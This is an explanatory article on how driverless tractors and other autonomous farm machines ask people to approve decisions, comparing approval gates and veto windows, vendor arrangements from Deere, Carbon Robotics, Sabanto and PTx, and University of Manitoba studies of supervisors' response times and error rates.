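# Human approval of autonomous farm operations: verification windows and response times

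## What is a verification window, and which farm decisions can have one?

Autonomous tractors, sprayers and weeding robots work a field with nobody in the cab. They steer themselves and switch their tools on and off, but people still make some decisions. When the software cannot determine whether something ahead is safe to drive over, the machine stops and sends a request to a person, who looks at a picture and answers. The verification window is the time from that request until the decision arrives or the request expires.

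Panfilov and Mann (2018), who studied how people monitor such machines on a screen, call this arrangement supervised autonomy. The machine can work by itself, but a person has to supervise it. That person, the supervisor, may be on site or at a distance. Satellite guidance uses position signals from satellites to steer the machine along planned lines. A geofence is a boundary on the digital map that the machine may not cross. The tractor in ASME's *Driverless Tractor for Hands-Off Farming* continually checks its position against one, to within an inch. An implement is a tool that a tractor pulls or carries, such as a plough, planter or sprayer.

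### One request, step by step

Suppose a driverless tractor is pulling a chisel plough through stubble at two in the morning while the farmer sleeps. A dark shape appears across its path, which may be a washed-out ditch or a shadow. The industry advertises this kind of overnight work, and a company manager told AgriNews (2025) that a farmer can start the machine, go home, sleep, and wake to a field ready for planting. Miller's (2023) article on the tractor maker John Deere, *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, uses almost the same puzzle ("a ditch I can't drive through or a shadow") to illustrate the exceptions that will always arise with image software, however good it gets.

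Detection happens on the machine. Software sorts the pixels of the camera image into classes such as ground, sky and large object, and Miller says this takes about 100 milliseconds.

The tractor stops at once, before anyone reviews what it detected. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes an early version that stopped for unknown objects within about ten metres. At an assumed 10 kilometres an hour, a tractor covers that distance in about 3.6 seconds. A company engineer says in the same article that human reviewers took about 23 seconds to agree on a false alarm and restart the tractor. A moving tractor would travel about 64 metres in that time, so the decision to stop cannot be left to a human reviewer.

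After the tractor stops, it sends five pictures to a remote reviewer, according to Tyler Zima of the dealer RDO Equipment, interviewed in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026). The maker or a contractor employs the reviewer to judge images from elsewhere. The farmer gets a phone alert with the image. A weak signal can delay or block these messages, and FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity among the things that could slow the spread of these machines.

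The farmer also has to notice the alert, and a farmer who is asleep may miss it even if it arrives on time. Zima argues that, because of the alert, no farmer will go half an hour without knowing that the machine is waiting. That claim is reasonable only for a farmer who is awake and carrying the phone.

The farmer then has to judge what the picture shows and choose a response. *Remote Operator to Observe and Rectify On-Vehicle Safety Systems* (Bybee, Colleni and colleagues, 2026) proposes buttons for continue, stop and wait, but it is a patent application and doesn't prove that such a product is in use. With the 2022 Deere tractor, the farmer could send the machine around the object, leaving a small patch unworked, or go to the field and move the object by hand. The command travels back over the same connection, and the tractor restarts.

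The window covers only part of this sequence. Suppose the tractor halts at 02:14:00 and sends its request five seconds later. The phone sounds at 02:14:15. The farmer wakes and picks it up at 02:17:00, studies the picture for 40 seconds and taps the button for a detour. The command arrives at 02:17:42, and the tractor moves off at 02:18:00, after standing still for four minutes. The verification window runs from the request to the arrival of the command and lasts 3 minutes 37 seconds. The response time, which consists of delivery, noticing, understanding and deciding, is two seconds shorter because it ends when the farmer decides. Noticing, which a sharper picture would not speed up, takes up three-quarters of the window in this example.

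Some stops have no verification window. Zima distinguishes stops by their cause. If dust blocks the view, the tractor waits for the air to clear and restarts on its own. If an object is in the way, someone can approve a detour from 400 miles away. If a person or vehicle has appeared, someone must return to the field before the tractor may resume, so the wait lasts at least as long as the drive.

### Approval gates and veto windows

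What happens if the farmer sleeps through the alert? The answer turns on a distinction much older than driverless tractors. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints a version from 2000 in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In paraphrase, the levels are these:

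1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports if the person asks.
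9. The computer acts, and reports if its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

For farm machines, the important distinction is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the machine has an approval gate and does nothing until a person says yes. At level 6, it has a veto window and will act after a set time unless a person says no. The two can look identical on a phone, with a picture, a proposal and a button, but they differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the owner sleeps through the alert, a tractor with an approval gate stays where it is until morning, and the farmer loses a night's work. With a veto window, the tractor drives on over the dark shape, and the farmer loses the chance to decide.

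Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022) describes an approval gate of this kind, in which the farmer receives a notification and uses a phone to give the tractor permission to route around an object. A hypothetical example of a veto window is an irrigation controller that notifies the grower at six in the evening that the pumps will start at ten unless the grower cancels.

The time-out default is what the machine does if nobody answers before the window closes. In a veto window, the default is to carry out the proposed action. In an approval gate, it can be anything else, such as keeping the request open, alerting a second person, or shutting down the tractor's engine for the night. If the tractor drives on after ten minutes without an answer, the gate has become a veto window. Bybee and colleagues criticize a similar problem in existing vehicles, which may wait through "arbitrary timeout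 intervals" and then proceed even though the operator never had enough detail to confirm that the way was clear.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes a similar distinction in different terms. With a human in the loop, the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. With a human on the loop, it works by itself under normal conditions, but a person can intervene. "On the loop" is broader than "veto window" because it can also cover systems that don't notify the person of a particular action or give them a fixed time to stop it.

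Shneiderman calls the single ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because more automation on it means less human control, and he argues for designs with high levels of both. Others objected that the levels gave engineers no guidance. In the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never meant as guidance.

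The halted tractor supports one of the critics' points, that a single level does not describe a whole machine. It stops first and reports afterwards, which is level 7, but it restarts only on approval, which is level 5. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a related refinement in 2000, when they split automation into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the dark-shape case, the cameras acquire the information and the tractor drives, while the person finishes the analysis and chooses the action. The levels are still useful if one applies them to each decision separately.

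### How long a farm decision can wait

For farm machines, as for undersea robots, some control steps must finish in less time than a picture takes to reach a distant operator and a command takes to return. The machine has to perform those steps alone, and a person can take part only in slower ones. The time available for a farm decision ranges from a fraction of a second to several days.

Decisions about single plants are the fastest. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026) reports on an implement that runs behind a driverless tractor, identifies individual plants and weeds, and treats only the spots that need it. UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018) describes other machines that do comparable work with camera-guided hoes or lasers. For example, if the implement moves at 5 kilometres an hour, or 1.4 metres a second, and its camera sits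 half a metre ahead of the nozzle, it has about 360 milliseconds to take the picture, classify the plant and aim. Reviewing every plant would also take a person too long. At ten plants per square metre, a hectare holds 100,000 plants, which would take almost 28 hours to review at one second each.

There is no verification window for each plant, so nobody approves individual shots from the nozzle. A person can approve the settings beforehand, such as what counts as a weed, how certain the classification must be before the nozzle fires, and how close to the crop it may fire.

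A person has seconds to minutes to decide whether the tractor can pass an obstacle, but only because the tractor has stopped. While it was moving, the dark shape had to be identified as a ditch or a shadow within 3.6 seconds. Once the tractor has stopped, the decision can wait until morning, but the delay uses up the night's working time.

Designers can also keep small faults from reaching a person. Conesa-Muñoz, Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Multi-Level Supervision to Effectively Monitor the Operations of a Fleet*, built a supervision system for three small autonomous tractors. In their example, wind keeps blowing out the pilot flame on an implement that burns weeds. This happens too quickly and too often for a person to deal with, so the equipment on the tractor relights the flame each time without messaging the operator. If the alarm stays on, the system treats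 it as a larger problem and notifies the operator, who makes the final decision.

The decision to start a job allows the most time for approval, usually hours and sometimes days. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, whose driverless tractor and eight-row planter plant 2,000 acres of row crops. Whether to begin on a given field depends on the soil and the forecast, and a request to start could stay open for a day while the machine sits in the yard. The same is true of starting an irrigation run or a spraying job, though a forecast of wind may shorten the time for spraying. A veto window is much easier to defend here than at the ditch, since the grower has a whole evening to see the message. Delay can still do harm if the farmer misses the best date for the work.

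A decision can have a verification window if the machine can wait safely and the benefit of a person's judgement outweighs the harm from the delay. A weeding robot could in principle stop safely at every plant, but the harm from the delays would far outweigh the benefit of having a person check each one.

### Approval before, during and after a job

In a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) text, Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming come before a field job and learning comes after it, so a person starts directing the machine well before the first alert.

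Zima's account of starting an autonomous tractor shows how much a farmer approves in advance. The farmer sets up the turns and implement controls in the cab, picks a starting point and climbs out. About 150 feet from the machine, the phone offers the option to start autonomous work. After the farmer swipes to confirm, the tractor sounds its horn, flashes its lights and sets off. The farmer can give this approval without hurry. It relies on earlier approvals, since someone has already driven the field's boundary so that the map does not lead the tractor over a fence post. In the system of Conesa-Muñoz and colleagues, the plan fixes each tractor's path, speed and implement state at every point and does not change during the job. A central computer can also prepare a weed map from drone images before any sprayer leaves.

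One swipe thus authorises thousands of actions that nobody will examine individually. *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2020), which analysed several existing systems, suggests that people need less attention as their control becomes less detailed. This saving is limited because farmers can approve in advance only what they have foreseen. Anything else needs approval during the job, which is the only kind that leaves a machine standing in a half-worked field.

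"Approval" after the work is done is really review, since nobody can refuse a furrow that the plough has already cut. Miller reports that Deere's farmers receive a list of stops at the end of a field, including stops that remote reviewers cleared without disturbing them, and Conesa-Muñoz and colleagues log every alarm for the operator to read later. After review, someone can go back to clear an object and finish the patch around it. Review can also lead to changes in the next job. Deere found that its tractors were making false stops, which are halts for something that is not a hazard, when they saw birds. Its engineers created an image class for birds, "floaters", and programmed the tractor to keep going when one appears, so birds no longer require a picture or an answer.

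## How do autonomous farm machines ask a person to decide?

When a driverless tractor stops in front of an irrigation pipe left across a field, the request for a decision may go to paid image reviewers, an operator in a control room, the farmer's phone, or someone working in the same field. These people have different views of the scene and can give the tractor different commands. Most public information about these arrangements comes from manufacturers, dealers and a few early customers, so it covers how the routine is meant to work better than how often it works.

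### Reviewers who see the picture before the farmer

In John Deere's 2022 design, a stopped tractor sent its images to the cloud, where several people examined them independently before any alert went to the farmer. If they all agreed that nothing was in the way, they restarted the tractor without alerting the farmer. Vision Systems Design reports a figure of 23 seconds for this review, from Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that trained the obstacle-detection software.

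TNW's *CES 2022* (2022) describes the reviewers as outside contractors in what was essentially a call centre. They had to decide whether the stop was a false alarm or the obstacle had gone away, as a deer might after a minute. An irrigation pipe is a real obstacle that doesn't move, so the reviewers would have passed the request to the farmer.

Bansal called the farmer's choice between a detour and a visit to the field a business decision. The description fits because the reviewers had already established that an object was in the way, and the farmer only had to decide whether avoiding a small unworked patch was worth the trip.

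The reviewers had to agree before the tractor could restart, so one doubtful reviewer could keep it stopped. That makes a wrong restart less likely, but reviewers looking at the same poor picture may all make the same mistake.

The 23-second average is a company figure, and Bansal gave neither the number of stops nor a range. It covers only false alarms, so it doesn't measure how long a farmer took to answer about a pipe. It also predates the commercial launch. Deere expected to ship only "more than 10" of the tractors for the fall of 2022, and a review team can answer faster for ten tractors than for a thousand.

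### Who answers a Deere tractor now?

Deere has since replaced this hardware with a second-generation system. Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025* describes 16 cameras with a range of 25 metres or more and a top speed of 19 kilometres an hour. The tractor must still stop before anyone can look at a camera image.

Company and dealer accounts differ on who looks at the picture. Jahmy Hindman, Deere's chief technology officer, told reporters before the launch that the system was "not augmented" with a teleoperator, meaning a person who controls the machine remotely. He said the customer uses a phone to follow the tractor's progress, change its settings and check whether it needs fuel, while the machine does the job without human intervention.

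A year later, the dealer Tyler Zima gave Kramer a different account. Zima said that the five pictures from a stopped tractor go to Blue River, which was monitoring the machines "right now" and would decide whether the tractor could route around the object or had to wait for an operator. But when Kramer summed this up by saying that the owner has to tell the machine what to do, Zima did not object, and then described the tractor as waiting for the farmer's decision.

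Michael Porter, who manages the marketing of large tractors at John Deere, says in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) that farmers can tell the tractor to go around an obstacle. On its product page, John Deere promises to alert the farmer when the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical fault, and does not mention reviewers.

These accounts are compatible if "teleoperator" means someone who drives, since a reviewer who chooses between a detour and a site visit is not driving. Blue River may still screen the pictures first and pass some decisions to the farmer, much as the contractors did in 2022. Zima's "right now" also suggests the arrangement may be temporary. This is the most plausible reading, but it is an inference, and a farmer would do well to check it before buying the system.

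For the irrigation pipe, the length of the verification window depends on who can order the detour. If Blue River can, the window depends on how quickly someone at a staffed desk gets to the picture. If only the farmer can, it also includes the time a busy farmer takes to notice the phone. Neither Zima nor Porter gives a figure for either case.

According to Zima, the farmer can also pause the tractor, have it stop at the end of a pass, or send it to a chosen point, such as the field entrance, where someone will refuel it. In Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025), Porter says farmers can watch the cameras, change speed or working depth, and direct the pass from a phone while operating another machine.

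A farmer can resume some interrupted jobs from another county, but Porter explained to Kramer (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, that someone has to be in the field to start a job.

Porter also expects one worker to manage two or three of these tractors. Two requests can then arrive at once, and one tractor has to wait while the worker deals with the other. A response time measured with a single tractor would not include that delay.

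Experienced users have found ways to reduce the number of requests. In *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025), Hindman says that farmers who have run the system for several seasons lay out their fields differently, because debris blowing past the cameras stops the tractor. Zima's customers simplified irregular field boundaries. On dusty, windy days, they sometimes had to choose between changing the tractor's heading and driving it themselves. These lessons come from a small group; in November 2025, Hindman said that the number of farms using the system "would round up to 100".

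### A control room that can drive the tractor

Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company known for its laser weeder, sends requests for a decision to its own staff. GeekWire reports that trained operators in Richland, Washington, monitor tractors fitted with the company's autonomous tractor kit and can take control when one meets an unexpected obstacle. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* lists a coyote and an irrigation pipe as examples of such obstacles.

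With this system, the tractor would stop at the pipe and an operator in Richland would examine the camera images. AgWeb's *Carbon Robotics adds autonomous tractor solution* quotes the chief executive, Paul Mikesell, as saying that operators can remotely drive the tractor past the obstacle and then carry on. The farmer might not be involved. The farmer's app shows the tractor's progress on a satellite map, but it shows the work itself only if the farmer has added a camera to the implement.

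Deere's 2022 reviewers could restart the tractor or leave it stopped. An operator who can also steer has more ways to solve the problem, but needs a better connection and has more to judge. For example, recognising a pipe in a photograph is easier than driving past it without catching the end of a wide implement.

Mikesell acknowledges part of this difficulty. The remote operators take a crash course on farm tractors, because time in a field helps them judge the size of what they see on a screen. Mikesell also claims that the roof cameras give a better view than the cab, and that low-orbit satellites have removed the connection problems that limited the project when it began in 2023. These are the seller's claims, and no published test supports them.

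The case for a control room rests on a complaint that Mikesell described to GeekWire. A farmer leaves a supposedly autonomous tractor to do eight hours of work and returns to find that it stopped after 45 minutes. A phone alert could prevent this lost time if the farmer noticed it and could respond. A control room has the advantage of assigning someone to respond, though that person must be on duty when the tractor stops.

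Carbon Robotics' *Carbon Autonomy* promises an "Immediate Response" and real-time intervention, but gives neither a response time in seconds nor the number of tractors each operator watches. The number of tractors matters as much as the response time. If one operator watched ten tractors, each tractor stopped twice an hour, and each stop took two minutes to resolve, the operator would be busy for 40 minutes of every hour. A new request would often arrive while another tractor was waiting.

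Carbon Robotics also advertised its product as the first and only one with real-time remote supervision and control, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Carbon Robotics Introduces the First and Only Tractor Autonomy Solution* (2025). Deere's contractors were already reviewing stops remotely in 2022, so the claim can be true only if it refers to continuous supervision combined with remote driving.

Austin Ochoa of Terra Gold Farms, a customer, says on the company's page that the farm can use one tractor twice as much as before because it runs day and night. This is useful evidence that the system does real work, but it doesn't show how quickly the control room staff respond. A tractor that can run at night without a driver could double its hours even if help came fairly slowly.

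Some decisions remain with the farmer. The company offers "Real Time Grower Decision Calls", in which the farmer talks to a remote operator who can take control of the tractor. It also promises alerts about implement faults, such as a build-up of debris or a broken shear bolt, which gives way before a more expensive part does. An operator in Richland can get a tractor past a pipe without knowing much about the farm, but the decision to keep working with a damaged implement is harder to delegate because the farmer bears the cost of poor work.

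### A farmer who answers alone

Kentucky farmer Quint Pottinger planted his 2026 crop with a driverless tractor, without a company running the operation for him. His tractor has a retrofit kit from Iowa-based Sabanto that uses cameras and sensors to detect obstacles. A separate system from Precision Planting shows him what the planter is doing.

According to Morgan, a text message woke the tractor's computer at about 5:30 in the morning. By six, Pottinger had checked the cameras and started the job, and the tractor planted until around midnight.

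The clearest examples of Pottinger giving approval during his season came when the tractor moved between fields. He told KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency* that when the tractor finishes a field, it goes to a transit point and sends him front, rear and side camera views with a message asking whether it is clear to cross. After he answers yes, it crosses into the next field and asks whether it may start planting, and he answers yes again.

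The two questions about a single move concern different things. Before the crossing, Pottinger has to consider what might be in the way between the fields. Before planting, he can check that the tractor is in the right place and that the new field is ready. If he misses a message, the tractor presumably waits, as it would at any approval gate. KET mentions no time limit.

A person can respond to faults during planting in more ways. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes Pottinger's plan before the season. The tractor and planter would send alerts to his iPad, and he would decide whether to fix the problem remotely, continue planting despite it, or send the tractor to a set location for someone to inspect it. Miller does not separate obstacle stops from planter faults. A blocked seed row might allow any of these responses, but planting could not simply continue with a pipe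 across the path.

The tractor may take longer to return to work if someone has to drive it. AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter* reports that after a manual takeover, the driver must bring the tractor back to where it stopped. The tractor also cannot reverse by itself, so people have to fill in the corners. In our pipe example, then, dragging the pipe away would probably be easier than driving around it and returning to the same spot.

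Before the season, Pottinger hoped to check the planter only every six hours. He told No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* that at first he felt the need to check it every five minutes, but that this faded as he came to rely on the text alerts. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours, done along with maintenance or a refill of fuel or seed.

His plan also spread the physical checks among several people. Whoever came in from the tractor's direction in the morning would fill the fuel tank and check the seed, Pottinger would look at noon, and the person closest to the tractor would check again in the evening. He would make a last check from home at about eleven. If the seed would not last the night, he would instruct the tractor to drive to the seed trailer when it ran low, so that it would not send him a request while he was asleep.

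The figures allow only a rough check of whether waiting for answers took up much of Pottinger's planting time. He told KET that he planted the whole corn crop, 840 acres, in ten and a half days, or 80 acres a day. A 20-foot planter moving at 3.5 miles an hour covers at most about 8.5 acres an hour, so planting alone must have taken almost nine and a half hours on an average day.

AgWeb reports a 12-hour working day, which would leave about two and a half hours for turning, refilling, repairs and waiting. Morgan describes a day from six until midnight, which would leave more than eight. AgWeb also gives a work rate of about ten acres an hour, which is more than this planter could cover at that speed. Pottinger evidently planted his corn quickly with one small machine, but we can't tell from these numbers how long it stood waiting for him.

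PTx, a brand of the machinery maker AGCO, offers a similar arrangement for tillage with its OutRun retrofit kit. PTx's *Tackle Tillage Timing* explains that the user first maps the field by driving along its boundaries and around the obstacles in it, then starts autonomous work and controls the tractor through a phone app. PTx says that live 360-degree video, images and alerts let the user manage the job from anywhere in the world. The map would include a fixed obstacle such as a telephone pole, but not a pipe that somebody left in the field after it was mapped.

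### A person working in the same field

Another version of OutRun takes commands from a person who is already in the field. It drives the tractor that pulls a grain cart, a trailer that carries grain from the combine harvester to a truck so that the combine can keep working. When the combine is full, its operator touches a button on a tablet to call the cart, a company representative told DTN/Progressive Farmer (2025).

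The other commands listed in PTx's *OutRun Retrofit Autonomy Kit* let the operator have the cart wait at a chosen place or send it to the truck. Here the operator usually starts the exchange, so much of the work involves no request from the machine and no verification window.

Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* describes the 2024 version, in which the tractor and cart still had to wait for the truck driver to climb into the cab and unload the grain. A faster alert would not have helped much if the driver was on the road with the previous load.

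If a pipe stops the cart, a combine operator, unlike a reviewer in a distant office, may be able to see it directly and can probably reach it within minutes. But the operator is also harvesting, so leaving the seat to move the pipe stops the combine too, which is the more expensive machine.

Being nearby helps less in an orchard, where trees block the view. Mobility Engineering also describes Deere's autonomous orchard tractor, which sprays at about four kilometres an hour for up to ten hours a day. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to tell trees from obstacles among dense branches. Igino Cafiero, who directs this work at Deere, says the orchard tractor's user interfaces are mostly the same as the tillage tractor's. So someone at the end of the row would probably judge a stop from a screen, as a distant farmer would, but could walk over if the picture was unclear.

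### Approving agronomic decisions

Agronomic decisions, such as how deep to plant, when to irrigate and whether to spray, concern the crop. These decisions do not usually begin with the machine stopping, because it may be working normally or may not have started yet.

This changes the consequences of a slow answer, as Pottinger's planter shows. Precision Planting's software lets Pottinger check seed rate, depth and ground contact remotely and adjust the planter as he would from the cab. It also notifies the farm when the planter's monitor records a fault. When he had trouble getting the seed deep enough at 3.5 miles an hour, he slowed the tractor to 2.8, and planting the field took an hour and a half longer.

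If a planter is placing seed at the wrong depth, it can continue while the farmer looks at the data and decides. No planting time is lost, but at 8.5 acres an hour, a half-hour delay in the decision would leave more than four acres planted at the wrong depth. A system that stopped for every such problem would protect those four acres but lose half an hour of planting.

Farmers can avoid some of these requests by approving limits beforehand. Tim Ford, a combine specialist at Deere, told AgriNews about a feature that lets the farmer set acceptable levels of grain loss, broken grain and foreign material, and the combine then adjusts its own settings. A driver still sits in the cab, but the same method could suit a driverless machine, which would need to request a decision only when it could not stay within the limits.

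Advice from whole-farm software is easy to confuse with a request for approval. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that turns years of field and machine data into practical insights "while keeping farmers in control". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a recommendation is level 4. The farmer can ignore it, and nothing happens until the farmer takes further action. The recommendation becomes an approval gate, level 5, only if the farmer's yes itself starts the pump or sends out the sprayer.

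To approve a software agent's proposal to spray this evening, for example, a farmer would need to see which field would be sprayed, the product and dose, the evidence of weeds or disease, and the wind forecast.

The offer would also need an expiry time based on the job. If the forecast gives calm air from six until nine and the spraying takes two hours, the offer should lapse at seven. Approval at half past seven would mean half an hour of spraying in the wind. If the farmer hasn't answered by seven, the system should by default drop the proposal and prepare another when the weather allows.

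### The arrangements compared

The table lists what companies, dealers and users have said about each arrangement. Only Deere's 2022 review includes a numerical response time, and that figure covers only false alarms.

| Arrangement | Who answers | What they see | What they can command | Stated response time | Time-out default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere, 2022 design | Several reviewers, then the farmer if the obstacle is real | Camera images; the farmer gets an alert | Reviewers: restart. Farmer: detour, or go and move the object | About 23 seconds for a false alarm (company figure); not published for the farmer | Not published |
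| Deere, second generation | Blue River, the farmer or both; accounts differ | Five pictures at Blue River; an alert, image and live video for the farmer | Detour or site visit; the farmer can also pause the tractor, send it to a set point, and change speed or depth | Not published | Not published |
| Carbon Robotics | Company operator in Richland, Washington | Camera images over a satellite link | Take control and drive past the obstacle | "Immediate" (company claim); no figure published | Not published |
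| Pottinger's farm, with Sabanto's kit | The farmer | Text alerts, camera views and planter data | Start, cross to the next field, continue, go to a set point, change planter settings | Not published | Not published |
| PTx OutRun, tillage | The user | Live video, images and alerts | Control the tractor through a phone app | Not published | Not published |
| PTx OutRun, grain cart | The combine operator; the truck driver for unloading in 2024 | A tablet, and often the cart itself | Call the cart, hold it at a chosen place, send it to the truck | Not published | In 2024, waited at the truck for the driver; otherwise not published |

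## How fast do supervisors respond, and how often are they right?

In simulations, people supervising a farm machine took 2.5 to 6 seconds on average to acknowledge a warning. When they also had to work out what was wrong and how urgent it was, the average times added up to about 16 to 18 seconds, and they misread the machine's condition about one time in nine. Nearly all of these measurements come from the University of Manitoba in Canada, where researchers time volunteers' reactions to a simulated machine, usually a sprayer.

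### Noticing a warning

Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, tested whether a sound or a vibration works better alongside a visual warning. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 35, 14 of them with some farming experience, sat in a tractor cab with two screens. They searched the internet for answers to agronomic questions on the upper screen, as a farmer might while a machine works by itself, and the lower screen showed a simulated sprayer. At random moments the simulation produced a fault and a visual alert, with either a sound or a buzz from a small motor strapped to the wrist. The volunteer then pressed a button marked "Alert Perceived".

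*Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) reports average response times to vibration and sound warnings. Every participant responded both in quiet and with a recording of a combine harvester playing at 78 decibels. In quiet, they took 2.46 seconds with the vibration and 2.50 with the sound. In noise, they took 2.45 and 2.49 seconds.

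The researchers concluded that vibration speeds up responses in quiet conditions but makes no significant difference in noise. That distinction is hard to see in the averages, where the gap was 34 milliseconds in quiet and 36 in noise. Even if the effect is real, a thirtieth of a second doesn't matter when the tractor has already stopped.

Other Manitoba experiments also don't settle which signal a designer should add to the picture. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, describes a comparison of seven kinds of warning: sight, sound, vibration and every combination of them. Sight with vibration produced the shortest response times against every background, but the advantage was statistically significant only in tractor noise, the reverse of what Ezeagba and her co-authors found. In a later experiment by Ezeagba,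 people without farming experience who were tested in noise responded about 0.7 seconds faster to sound than to vibration.

Eye-tracking recordings were usable for 16 people, who looked away from the web search within about half a second of the warning. They therefore spent most of the two and a half seconds taking in the alert and pressing the button. Their quick noticing is unsurprising, since the alert appeared on a screen directly below the one they were reading.

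### Working out what the warning means

Pressing "Alert Perceived" shows only that somebody has noticed the signal. Ezeagba tested the later steps in two experiments, each with 25 new volunteers and one kind of signal at a time. In the first, volunteers identified which part of the sprayer the signal referred to (nozzle, boom or tank) and whether that part's condition was normal. In the second, volunteers chose among nine descriptions that differed in urgency. For example, a tank at 25% needed a refill within half an hour, while an empty tank required stopping immediately.

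| Signal | Correct part and condition | Correct urgency | Average time to judge urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured letter on the screen | 97% | 89% | 7.0 seconds |
| Sound | 87% | 62% | 10.8 seconds |
| Vibration | 76% | 50% | 10.6 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favours the screen, which showed the letter N, B or T, whereas the sound and vibration signals spelled out the same letter in Morse code, which people had practised only briefly. So we can learn little from the results about spoken warnings. They do support the modest conclusion that a phone's buzz can make a farmer look at the screen but cannot replace what the screen shows.

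Ezeagba's last experiment tested the steps together. Twenty-five people without farming experience and five working farmers supervised simulated cultivators and a planter amid combine noise, with the web search still running on the upper screen. Each person received nine visual warnings with sound and nine with vibration. They tapped the screen to acknowledge each warning, then picked the machine's condition from a list, and then the description that matched its urgency.

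| Average time or error rate | Non-farmers, sound | Non-farmers, vibration | Farmers, sound | Farmers, vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the warning | 5.3 s | 6.0 s | 5.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Identify the condition | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.7 s | 5.8 s |
| Judge the urgency | 5.7 s | 6.2 s | 6.4 s | 6.6 s |
| Sum of the three averages | 15.6 s | 16.9 s | 17.1 s | 17.9 s |
| Wrong condition | 10.7% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
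| Wrong urgency | 5.8% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

These totals are sums of Ezeagba's averages, and she did not time the whole sequence as one task. They are of the same order as Deere's 23 seconds for clearing a false alarm, though Deere's reviewers were judging photographs and had to agree.

People took about twice as long to acknowledge a warning here as in the sprayer experiment, probably because they were following several machines and had more signals to tell apart. If so, even the simplest part of the response depends heavily on what else is on the screen, and the figure of two and a half seconds is not a reliable estimate for a different product.

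The farmers took about a second longer than the others to identify a condition, but little can be concluded from this because there were only five farmers, and their average age was 40, compared with 28 for the rest. Their error rates are also imprecise, since each is based on 45 answers and one answer changes the rate by more than two percentage points. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

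Ezeagba counts all wrong answers equally, but on a farm it matters a good deal which mistake a supervisor makes. Mistaking an empty tank for a low one leaves part of the field unsprayed, while mistaking a low tank for an empty one only stops the machine too soon.

### Does live video help?

Two other Manitoba theses tested whether live video helps people to supervise a sprayer, and their results point in opposite directions.

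Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, had 20 people with no farming experience supervise a simulated sprayer for two periods of about ten minutes each. Each period contained eight faults, such as a blocked nozzle or a boom (the long arm that carries the nozzles) at the wrong height. When something failed, indicators turned from green to red and a bar at the top of the screen drew attention to the fault. In one period only, two extra screens showed recorded video of the left and right booms. People clicked when they detected a fault and then chose its name from a list.

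Participants correctly named 150 of 160 faults (94%) with video and 126 of 160 (79%) without it. They took 3.0 seconds to respond with video and 2.9 without, which was not a significant difference. Nunoo concludes that video made responses both faster and more accurate, but his measurements show only the gain in accuracy.

Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, found that video made people worse at identifying faults. Seventeen volunteers, five of them with farming experience, each completed 24 trials of about two minutes. Half the trials showed only gauges, and the other half added a second screen with four camera views. People used paper forms to mark the faults they saw, so the experiment produced no response times.

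Supervisors answered correctly 93% of the time with gauges alone and 84% of the time with video added. Most of the drop came from small gauges, such as fuel level and pump pressure, where accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. Accuracy hardly changed for blocked nozzles, where an icon changed from a green circle to a red square.

Panfilov also showed some faults on video only, to imitate a failed sensor. People caught 35% of the blocked nozzles and 27% of the wrong speeds, but fewer than 3% of the wrong boom heights and none of the times the sprayer left its path. At the start of the session, they split their viewing time about equally between the video and the gauges. By the end, they spent almost 70% of it on the gauges.

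These results mostly measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Panfilov's needles drifted into a red zone without an alert, so people had to search for trouble, and looking at the video took their eyes off the gauges. Nunoo's display alerted people that something had failed, and the video could then help them decide what it was. Video may well hinder a search for problems but still help someone confirm what an alarm has pointed out.

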